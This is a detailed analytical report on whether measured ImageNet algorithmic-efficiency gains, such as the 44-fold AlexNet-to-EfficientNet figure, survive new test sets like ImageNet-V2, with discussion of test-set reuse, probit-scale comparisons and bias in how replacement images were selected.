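# Whether ImageNet efficiency gains survive new test sets and distribution shift

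## What is an ImageNet efficiency gain, and how could it mislead?

Image classification means naming the object in a photograph. Since 2012 the best programs for it have been neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. During training, a computer runs the examples through the network many times, and after each batch it adjusts millions of numerical weights to move the network's answers closer to the labels. Training takes a great deal of arithmetic, but researchers have found network designs and training procedures that reach the same accuracy with less. An efficiency gain measures this reduction. The standard measurements for images come from a single dataset, ImageNet, so the newer methods may save less on other photographs.

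The best-known estimate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) later used a statistical method to estimate a halving time of nine months. Forecasting work such as *GATE* (2025) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has since used that estimate.

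### The dataset and its scores

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the full ImageNet collection as about 14.2 million pictures sorted under 21,841 concepts. In work on efficiency, "ImageNet" means the smaller set that the annual competition has used since 2012, with 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers searched for the class names in several languages on image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture showed its class. They included a picture only if a convincing majority of workers agreed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

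Each image has exactly one label, even when it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so a network that predicts "apple" isn't clearly wrong. For this reason the competition allowed five predictions per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the network's five predictions, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose label is the network's first prediction. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy is about 79%, much higher than its top-1 accuracy of about 56%.

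The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images private and scored submissions on a server. Most researchers instead scored their own networks on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels anyone can download. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, the paper that introduced the widely used VGG networks, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) say that for most experiments "we used the validation set as the test set". Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, report that most papers both developed and tested their models on the validation images. The official example code of PyTorch, a popular programming library, also scores the network on these images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best-scoring version, according to Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) in *On Hyperparameter Tuning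 on the Test Set*. So the ImageNet accuracy in a paper is usually accuracy on images that the researchers could test on as often as they liked.

### How Hernandez and Brown arrived at 44

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. Practitioners call one full pass through the training images an epoch, and the total follows from a simple product:

training compute = operations per image × images per epoch × number of epochs

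"Operations per image" covers running the image forward through the network and then working backwards to adjust the weights, which together take about three times as many operations as the forward run alone. For AlexNet, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* multiplies 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps by two because each step is two operations, by three for the forward and backward work, by 1.2 million images, and by 90 epochs. The total is a little under 5 × 10^17 operations. An independent estimate, based on how long the original training took on two graphics cards, gives nearly the same total.

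Hernandez and Brown set a target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of a standard re-implementation of AlexNet (the 2012 paper reported 83.0% for the original). They then trained fifteen later networks, mostly from public code, nearly all with the same few settings on a 90-epoch schedule. For each network, they multiplied the number of epochs it took to reach the target by the compute used per epoch. The table gives their results for the networks that held the efficiency record at some point.

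| Network | Epochs to reach AlexNet's score | Billion operations per image (forward run) | Total compute (10^15 operations) | Factor from fewer epochs | Factor from cheaper epochs | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
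| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

(Hernandez and Brown head the total column "teraflop/s-days", but its entries agree with their own formula only as multiples of 10^15 operations. They also count a multiply-and-add as one operation, which is why AlexNet's total is lower here than in the sum above. Neither point affects the ratios.)

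The last row gives the headline result, a 44-fold reduction in training compute. EfficientNet-b0 needs 4 epochs where AlexNet needs 90, a factor of 22, and each epoch takes half as much compute, a factor of 2.0. The relative size of these two factors varies a good deal from row to row. GoogLeNet uses more than twice as much compute per epoch as AlexNet and comes out ahead only because it needs so few epochs. The ShuffleNets owe most of their advantage to using less compute per image.

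These comparisons set a fully trained AlexNet against later networks that are only partly trained. The target is AlexNet's final score, so its whole training run counts, while the count for every other network stops when it overtakes that score. EfficientNet-b0 does so after four epochs. The later networks score much higher when fully trained. In Hernandez and Brown's own runs, GoogLeNet ended at 88.0% top-5 accuracy and ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, at 92.8%. A network four epochs into its training may get as many images right as a finished AlexNet but not the same ones, and the ImageNet score would not show the difference. Studies of new test images almost always examine finished networks, so their findings apply to the factor of 44 only by inference.

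### How fragile the number is

Hernandez and Brown note that AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62 and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the last 28 epochs. If training had stopped at epoch 62, the same method of measuring efficiency would have given a 30-fold gain.

The learning rate has an even larger effect. It controls how much the weights change at each training step, and in 2012 researchers usually cut it tenfold every 30 epochs. On that schedule, many of the newer networks overtook AlexNet at epoch 31, immediately after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore used a smooth decline instead for every network they trained except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. The change is defensible, since a better schedule is itself an improvement in method, and AlexNet probably had little to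 gain from one because it had to reach its own final score. But this choice, which most readers would consider minor, changed many of the measurements by more than the move from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet did.

That final step also has the weakest support. The four-epoch figure came from EfficientNet's designers, not from training runs by Hernandez and Brown, and the designers used a shorter warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises to its full value) than they normally did. The count is also in whole epochs, so rounding has a large effect when the number is this small. At five epochs, the factor would have been about 36.

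To check whether their result depended on the choice of target, Hernandez and Brown repeated the measurement with ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9% top-5, as the target. A larger EfficientNet reached it in 71 epochs with a tenth of the compute, which meant that efficiency had doubled every 17 months over about four years. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months in their main result. But in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of the same field, the rate measured this way could vary by around a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one. Older networks can reach an easy target with more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant, but they may be unable to reach a hard one with any feasible amount. The two findings are compatible because AlexNet cannot reach 92.9% at all, so the second measurement had to start from a newer baseline. Similar rates from two different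 baselines do not show how the rate would change if a single baseline were measured against a range of targets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a similar problem in language models, where the measured rate depends strongly on which older algorithm serves as the reference.

The factor also excludes computation used before the final training run. EfficientNet's designers used architecture search, in which a computer tries many candidate designs, and such searches can take a lot of computation. OpenAI estimated that one earlier search, for a different network, used about 1.9 × 10^21 operations, some 4,000 times as many as AlexNet's entire training run. However, Hernandez and Brown argue that their approach understates overall progress, because it doesn't count AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods and because nobody had tuned the later networks to reach 79.1%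 quickly. I don't know how to weigh these effects against each other, but this report doesn't need to, because its question is whether the saving, whatever its exact size on ImageNet, also exists on new test sets and under distribution shift.

### Three kinds of fit

Suppose a researcher trains 100 equally good variants of a network and publishes the one with the highest validation score. On 50,000 images, a score near 79% has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points. The best of 100 independent draws is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the published score would be almost half a point too high. The inflation could in principle grow over many years and hundreds of papers, as each design builds on the last winner. Fitting designs to the particular test images in this way is called adaptive overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues measured it on a small scale on other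 datasets by choosing among 30 training configurations, once by their scores on the test images and once by their scores on separate images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the two procedures picked configurations with the same test score in 48% of runs, and the average advantage from choosing by test scores was about half the ordinary variation between runs. That is mildly reassuring, though one round of tuning is weak evidence about the effect of a decade of it.

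New photographs, gathered in the same way as the old ones, would expose this kind of fit. The difficulty is that no one can gather them in exactly the same way. Recht and colleagues split the change in a network's error into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the wider populations of images they were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of adaptive overfitting, the second is the effect of a difference between the populations, and the third is sampling error, which for 10,000 new images is at most about one percentage point either way. For a single network, we can measure only the sum. Comparing many networks can reveal adaptive overfitting, because it should make later designs, which have been tuned more on the old images, lose more accuracy on the new ones.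 Recht and colleagues built a replacement test set, ImageNet-V2, that makes this comparison possible. They acknowledge that the comparison would miss inflation that affected every network equally.

A network can also fit ImageNet's particular kind of images and labels without any inflation of this sort. The pictures come from web searches, crowd workers approved them, and 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. In the average class the object fills about 36% of the frame, against 24% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark. Skill at telling terriers apart, or at guessing whether a picture containing a strawberry and an apple is labelled "strawberry" or "apple", would raise the score on any new sample collected the same way but would help much less on other photographs. Researchers can test for this by running trained networks, without retraining them, on images that were selected, photographed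 or labelled differently. Lower scores alone are weak evidence, since harder pictures lower every network's score. It would be stronger evidence if newer networks lost more accuracy than older ones that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

The remaining possibility is that the methods themselves, and not just any one trained network, are suited to ImageNet in particular. Designers chose layer sizes, image resolutions and learning-rate schedules by what worked when training on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post that accompanied the 44-fold result, required vision entries in its public efficiency ranking to train on ImageNet alone. Networks designed this way might learn quickly from ImageNet but slowly from, say, a few thousand medical scans. Testing this requires retraining the old and new methods on the other dataset and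 comparing the compute each needs to reach a fixed score there. But Recht and colleagues point out that an earlier study of this type used existing test sets, so it could not rule out adaptive overfitting, and that it did not measure the effect of small changes in how images are collected.

Hernandez and Brown give a reason to expect a good part of the saving to survive such retraining. They credit the saving mainly to sparser connections, normalisation of the signals between layers, shortcut connections that skip layers, better scaling of network size, and architecture search, all of which they regard as fairly independent of the task. Architecture search seems the most likely of the five to produce gains specific to ImageNet, since it selects designs directly by their scores. But EfficientNet improved on ShuffleNet v2 by a factor of only 1.8, so even if that entire improvement were specific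 to ImageNet, a 25-fold saving would remain.

### Accuracy gains and efficiency gains

Most studies of new test images report accuracy, while the factor of 44 is a ratio of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI in general, where better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability or increase the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute. On a graph of accuracy against compute, the efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between two networks' learning curves, and the accuracy gain is the vertical distance.

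Hernandez and Brown's measurements show that a large gain in final accuracy and a gain in efficiency can occur separately. VGG-11 finished at 86.8% top-5 accuracy, far above AlexNet, but needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's level. SqueezeNet reached that level with 3.6 times less compute than AlexNet, though it finished at 80.6%, barely better than AlexNet.

Changing the test images can also change the accuracy gain without changing the efficiency factor. Let C_old(a) and C_new(a) be the compute that an older and a newer method need to reach ImageNet accuracy a, so that the efficiency factor is C_old(a) / C_new(a). Suppose that a network with ImageNet accuracy a scores g(a) on another set of images, and that g is the same increasing function for both methods at every stage of training. Each method then reaches g(a) on the new images at the same point in training as it reaches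 a on ImageNet, so the efficiency factor is the same on both sets, however low the new scores are. If g halved every accuracy difference between networks, the accuracy gain would halve and the factor would still be 44.

The efficiency gain changes if the two models differ in accuracy on the new images when their ImageNet accuracy is equal. If EfficientNet-b0 did worse than AlexNet in that comparison, it would have to train longer to catch up. If it needed six epochs instead of four, the efficiency gain would drop from 44-fold to about 30-fold. A fully trained EfficientNet could still beat AlexNet comfortably on the new images, so the accuracy gain could carry over even if part of the efficiency gain were lost.

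The compute needed to gain a point of accuracy depends on the stage of training. EfficientNet-b0 reached 79.1% in four epochs, an average of about 20 points per epoch. Its progress must have slowed by the end, but it could probably make up a shortfall of a point or two with little extra training. AlexNet spent 28 epochs, nearly a third of its run, on its last 0.3 points, so an error of that size in its score is enough to move the efficiency factor between 30 and 44.

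## Did years of reusing the same test images inflate the scores?

Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs by repeating ImageNet's original procedure and ran 67 existing classifiers on them. Every classifier scored lower on the new set, ImageNet-V2, but the ranking hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new images were somewhat harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop. That conclusion holds up fairly well, but one supporting argument, that better networks lost less accuracy, is weaker because it depends on measuring the loss in percentage points.

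### Building the new test set

Recht and colleagues chose to replicate the 50,000 validation images because researchers tune their models on them. Almost all of these images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team searched Flickr for the name and synonyms of each of the 1,000 classes. They started with photographs taken and uploaded in the year from 11 July 2012, the day after the final release of the competition data, because ImageNet's collectors might already have used up the good photographs from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on networks trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such networks classify easily. Where a class yielded too few pictures, they added search words, extended the period by a year, or picked new terms by hand. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

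Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 images and selected those that contained the target class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid included at least six images from the original validation set, so the same workers rated original and new images. For each class, Recht and colleagues sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in roughly the same proportions. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the original.

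Finally, they removed near-duplicates and reviewed every image themselves, replacing unsuitable ones until the set stopped changing after 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the great white sharks were museum models or statues, a larger share than in the original, so they swapped some for live sharks. Such choices are subjective and could have biased the result, but the researchers scored no classifier on the images until the set was complete. When they later tested the earlier versions, they found that their reviewing had raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points, so it can't explain why scores fell.

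### Lower scores in almost the same order

Of the 67 classifiers, 64 were convolutional neural networks, the type that includes AlexNet and its successors. The other three used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises a picture through hand-designed features. The most accurate classifier was PNASNet, a convolutional network from 2018.

Recht and colleagues report that top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though their full results for the neural networks range from 10.3 to 13.6. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and PNASNet from 82.9% to 72.2%. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.1%, which they compare to losing about five years of progress, since the best entry in the 2013 competition had already reached 89%. Chance can't explain drops this large, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about two points either way at 99.99% confidence.

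The order of the classifiers barely moved. By top-1 accuracy, 32 of the 67 kept exactly the same rank and none moved more than five places. A straight line summarises the neural networks' scores well:

acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2

A network that scored one percentage point higher on the old images scored, on average, 1.11 points higher on the new ones. The 95% confidence interval for this slope is 1.07 to 1.19.

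This pattern makes it possible to test for overfitting. ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy fell by 8.2 points, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the cause was overfitting (which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap) or harder images (the distribution gap). The two should affect a long series of networks differently. In the extreme case of overfitting, each new network would score higher on the old images while scores on the new images levelled off. Harder images would lower every network's score but leave the ranking mostly unchanged.

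The results look much more like the effect of harder new images than of overfitting to the old ones. PNASNet beats AlexNet by 26 points on the old images and 28 on the new ones. If half of its original lead had come from fitting the old images, the lead should have shrunk to about 13 points.

Recht and colleagues ran a second check using only existing ImageNet images. They divided 250,000 of the training images into five groups of 50,000. They then trained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding back one group as a test set and replacing it in the training data with the original validation images. If the design of ResNet-50 had been fitted to the validation images, the model should have done worse on images that had never served as a test set. Its top-5 accuracy was between 92.55% and 92.62% on the five held-back groups, compared with 92.5% on the original validation set and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2.

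This is the most direct evidence that the adaptivity gap is small, at most a few tenths of a point for this network, but it covers only one network design, from 2015. The training images came from several search engines and may be slightly easier, which could hide a little overfitting. Designers also watch how well their networks do on them.

Recht and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 2,000 new images and 34 classifiers. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute, so researchers have probably tuned on it more heavily than on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and the ranking again held. They also retuned the learning rate and two other settings of a VGG network that had lost 8.3 points, this time directly on the new images. If the original settings had suited only the old test images, retuning should have recovered much of the loss,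 but the best result was 85.8%, up from 85.3%.

### Percentage points and the probit scale

Since the slope of the line is above 1, networks with higher accuracy lost fewer points. Recht and colleagues take this to mean that robustness improves with accuracy. They also cite it as evidence against overfitting, which would normally produce a slope below 1. Both arguments depend on a percentage point meaning the same thing at every level of accuracy, and it probably doesn't. A network with 95% accuracy has few errors left to correct, so each further point is hard to gain, and it has few borderline successes to lose when the pictures get harder.

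The probit scale is a standard way to allow for this. It replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A rise from 50% to 60% is the same size on this scale as a rise from 90% to about 94%. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits their ImageNet scores, which range from 21% to 83%, better on this scale than in percentages.

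They also offer a simple model of why. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the probit scale the Φ disappears, and accuracy becomes a straight-line function of skill. The scores on two test sets then also lie on a line:

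Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = u × Φ⁻¹(acc_orig) + v

where u = √(σ_orig² + 1) / √(σ_new² + 1) and v = (μ_orig − μ_new) / √(σ_new² + 1).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, u is 1 and every network loses the same amount on the probit scale. Each network in this model has the same skill on both sets, so none has overfitted and none is more robust than another. Recht and colleagues present the model as one way the line could arise, not as the true explanation.

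Their published scores can be used to check how much of the slope this accounts for. The first two columns of figures below are their top-1 results. The other three are calculated from those results and are not findings they report. The third gives each classifier's drop on the probit scale, and the last two compare the fitted line with a rule that subtracts 0.35 probit units from every score.

| Classifier | Original (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | Probit drop | Fitted line predicts (%) | Constant drop of 0.35 predicts (%) |
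|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, smallest | 21.2 | 15.0 | 0.24 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 | 24.1 | 0.32 | 18.8 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 0.31 | 42.5 | 42.6 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 55.8 | 0.35 | 56.4 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 0.37 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 0.34 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 0.36 | 71.8 | 72.6 |

For the neural networks, the constant drop predicts the new scores about as well as the fitted line does, with one adjustable number instead of two. It does far better on the Fisher vectors, which Recht and colleagues left out when they fitted the line. (Their version of this method scored well below the published results, so it is only a rough baseline.)

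The constant drop in probit units also produces a percentage slope above 1 by itself. With that drop, AlexNet would score 42.6% and PNASNet 72.6%. The gap between them would be 30.0 points, compared with 26.4 on the old images, so the slope would be 1.14. More generally, if every network loses d probit units, the percentage slope at an original probit score of z is exp(dz − d²/2). This is above 1 whenever z is greater than d/2, which for d = 0.35 means an original accuracy above about 57%. AlexNet, the weakest of the neural networks, has 56.5%, so for practically every network in the study, a uniform loss would have looked like robustness that grew with accuracy.

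The same is true of CIFAR-10, where the slope in percentages was much steeper, at 1.69. The best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of the older, non-neural methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The second loss is about four times the first in percentage points, but both are 0.45 on the probit scale. The other 32 classifiers lost between 0.40 and 0.57 on that scale, with no sign that the better ones lost less.

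On ImageNet, the better networks may have lost slightly more accuracy, measured in probit units. AlexNet dropped by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36, so the slope between them is about 0.94. The sampling error on each new score is around 0.025, so a slope of 0.94 is barely distinguishable from 1 with these two networks alone. The difference is larger for top-5 accuracy, the measure behind the 44-fold efficiency estimate. AlexNet fell from 79.1% to 67.4%, or 0.36 probit units, and PNASNet fell from 96.2% to 90.1%, or 0.49 units. The slope between them is 0.87, although PNASNet lost only about half as many percentage points as AlexNet.

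So the slope in percentages is not evidence that better networks are more robust. The case against serious overfitting still holds, because it depends only on the weaker claim that progress on the old images carried over to the new ones. Most of it did, in both percentages and probit units. In probit units, PNASNet's lead over AlexNet on the new images is 94% of its lead on the old ones for top-1 accuracy and 87% for top-5.

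If overfitting caused the whole shortfall, it lowered PNASNet's scores by about two points or less. Had PNASNet lost only as many probit units as AlexNet, it would have scored 73.7% top-1 instead of 72.2%, and 92.2% top-5 instead of 90.1%. Its lead over AlexNet on the new images is much larger, at 28 points top-1 and 23 points top-5. The shortfall could also have other causes. The new images might vary more in difficulty, which would make u less than 1 in the model above, or a few of them might have wrong or ambiguous labels, which would limit the best networks most. But the two-point estimate assumes that a series of networks with no overfitting would have a slope of exactly 1. If their true slope would have been higher, overfitting could have lowered the scores by more.

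### Why reuse did so little harm

In theory, reuse could have inflated the scores much more. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the two standard results. If researchers fix k networks before anyone sees the n test images, the largest error among their scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If they can choose each network based on earlier scores, the error can grow to the order of √(k / n) in the worst case. For 1,000 networks and 50,000 images, ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives about 1.2 percentage points and the second about 14, which is as large as the biggest drop on ImageNet-V2.

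Worst-case overfitting requires a strategy that no honest researcher would follow. On a two-class task, for example, someone could submit many sets of random answers, reverse those that score below 50%, and combine them all by majority vote. The combined answers would beat chance on that test set but not on any other. Ordinary research is less extreme, but it also uses earlier scores to choose later designs, so the lack of serious overfitting needs some explanation.

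One possibility is that researchers pay attention only to clear improvements. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a scoring rule for machine learning competitions based on this principle. The organiser announces a new classifier's test error, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old figure, so the participant learns nothing from small random differences between submissions. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can receive at most about a hundred announced improvements, however many classifiers they submit, which limits how much they can learn about the hidden labels. For k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best score is of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k.

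Recht and colleagues note that researchers may follow a similar rule without meaning to, since they tend to build on a new design only if it clearly beats the previous best. I find this plausible but incomplete. For 1,000 networks and 50,000 images, again ignoring constants, the formula still allows an error of about 7 points, so it doesn't explain why the actual effect was so much smaller. The rule also describes efficiency research less well than accuracy research, because a network that needs much less compute may be worth building on even if it is slightly less accurate.

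Another part of the explanation is that the networks tend to get the same images right and wrong. Mania and colleagues compared 66 of the classifiers from the ImageNet-V2 study in pairs. On average, the two classifiers in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected from classifiers with the same accuracies but independent errors. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

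When networks succeed on the same images, the choice of test images mostly raises or lowers their scores together, so picking the best network inflates the score less. For 100 equally good networks with independent errors, the inflation was almost half a point. With 85% agreement, a rough calculation gives 0.3 points. Mania and colleagues measure the benefit by how many networks researchers could safely test. Under a standard bound, researchers could test about 257,000 networks before reaching a 5% chance that any score is wrong by more than one point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. But these figures apply only to networks chosen in advance, and Mania and colleagues' guarantee is weaker for networks chosen in response to earlier scores.

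They also ran an architecture search on CIFAR-10 and compared its 20 highest-scoring designs, which averaged 96.9% accuracy. Pairs of these designs were both right or both wrong on 97.6% of the images, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their errors were independent. So even an automatic search that used earlier scores to choose each new design was choosing among very similar networks.

Having many classes also makes it harder to overfit to a reused test set. Random answers are right half the time with two classes but almost always wrong with 1,000, so with 1,000 their score gives much less information about the labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that the number of scores someone must see to overfit by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They left the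 exact worst case open, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled it.

Feldman and colleagues also tried to overfit to ImageNet's validation set on purpose. They started with a version of ResNet-50 that had 75.1% accuracy and gave their attack 5,200 scores. Starting from the network's class probabilities, the attack raised accuracy by 0.42 percentage points. Focusing on the 10,000 images the network was least confident about increased the gain to 1.44 points, and choosing only between the network's top two guesses for each of those images increased it to 3.0.

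I think this is the most informative of the theoretical studies, because it quantifies how much deliberate cheating could raise scores. Feldman and colleagues suppose that ordinary tuning has added thousands of evaluations on these images, about as many as their attack used, and that tuning that isn't trying to overfit should gain much less than 3 points. But the result also shows that 1,000 classes protect less against overfitting than they seem to, since a good network narrows most images down to a few plausible labels. Their attack also used only overall scores, while researchers can learn more by downloading the validation labels and studying individual mistakes.

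Evidence from Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, supports the same conclusion. Kaggle ranks participants publicly on one set of test data during a competition, then decides the final ranking on another set, which it uses only once. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on the two sets in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The competitions involved many kinds of data and model, so the result isn't specific to images. But participants had fewer opportunities to overfit than ImageNet researchers have had, because each competition lasted a limited time and Kaggle restricts how often they can submit.

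More recent work on automatic tuning is less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined how often searches over training settings ended with a choice that did worse on new data than one they had already tried. This happened in about 40% of the searches, and the two neural network designs in the study were among the methods most prone to it. Small losses from tuning therefore seem common, though large ones are rare.

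### Inflation shared by every network

Comparing networks can't rule out an inflation that they all share. If every score on the validation set were three points too high, the ranking would still carry over to ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues say that detecting a shared inflation would probably require new test images drawn at random from the original collection, and they knew of no such set for ImageNet. They recommend that the makers of future datasets keep such a test set hidden for several years.

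The test on held-back training images bears on this problem, although Recht and colleagues don't present it that way. Those images had never served as a test set, so if ResNet-50's validation score were inflated by three points, its score on them should have been about three points lower. Its score was slightly higher. Inflation could still be hidden if the training images were easier by almost exactly the same amount, but that would be quite a coincidence.

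The Kaggle results are also relevant because Kaggle, according to Blum and Hardt, makes its public and final test sets by splitting a single set in two. Comparing scores on the two therefore largely avoids the main problem with ImageNet-V2, which is that its new images may be of a different kind. If reuse had inflated every participant's score, scores would generally be lower on the final set than on the public one. Mania and colleagues also mention that Yadav and Bottou made a new test set for MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, and observed no overfitting.

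The choice of images also explains part of the drop, which leaves less for shared inflation to explain. When Recht and colleagues chose the pictures with the highest selection frequencies from the same candidates, average top-1 accuracy was about 2 points above the original. The choice of images alone can therefore move scores by more than the whole drop. Given this and the ResNet-50 test, I think shared inflation of several points is unlikely, though inflation of a few tenths of a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

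The efficiency factor of 44 would change only if reusing the test images had inflated the scores of AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 by different amounts at the point where their ImageNet scores match.

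## How much do scores depend on how images and labels were chosen?

The choice of photographs can change scores as much as several years of improvements in networks. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, changing only the rule for picking ten images per class, and reviewed all three by hand to remove wrong labels. Average top-1 accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and easiest sets. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in their study, excluding AlexNet and the similarly weak SqueezeNets.

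| Test set | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency (ImageNet-V2) | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | At least 70% of workers picked the image | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | The ten images that workers picked most often | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

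Across the three new sets, accuracy rises with selection frequency. But the networks classified the original validation images nearly as accurately as TopImages, even though the original images had an average selection frequency of only 0.71, lower than in any of the new sets. Linear interpolation between Threshold0.7 and TopImages suggests that workers would have to select new images about 90% of the time for the networks to match their accuracy on the original set.

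### How noisy votes select harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace much of this discrepancy to the small number of workers who judged each image. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all such workers who would pick it, and about ten votes give only a rough estimate of that share. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but using them to match new images to old ones still produces a harder test set.

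A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 90% of workers would pick a clear image and 60% would pick a doubtful one. ImageNet's makers had already filtered the original images, so let 80% of those be clear, against 30% of the unfiltered Flickr pool. Now take one image from each source, and suppose that eight of ten workers pick it. Exactly eight votes has a probability of 0.194 for a clear image and 0.121 for a doubtful one, so Bayes' rule gives the chance that each image is clear:

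original image: (0.8 × 0.194) / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) = 0.87

Flickr image: (0.3 × 0.194) / (0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.121) = 0.41

Both images have a measured frequency of 0.80, but their expected true frequencies are 0.86 and 0.72. Treating them as a match therefore replaces an easier image with a harder one. More votes would reduce this mismatch but not remove it. If 32 of 40 workers had picked each image, the expected true frequencies would be 0.89 and 0.82.

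Engstrom and colleagues derive the same effect for smooth distributions. If true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original set, and n workers judge each image, then the matched set is a mixture:

matched set = n / (n + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new test set is effectively unfiltered Flickr images. With 40 workers, it would be 9%.

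Recht and colleagues could not detect this from their averages of 0.73 and 0.71, because they used the same votes to choose the new images and to check the match. Engstrom and colleagues compare this reuse to tossing many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look two-headed, but they would land heads only about half the time if tossed again.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes, from 40 workers per image, for ImageNet-V2 and part of the original validation set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 was now 4.5 points lower, after being two points higher in the earlier votes. Both averages rose, probably because the researchers paid more and hired only workers with good records.

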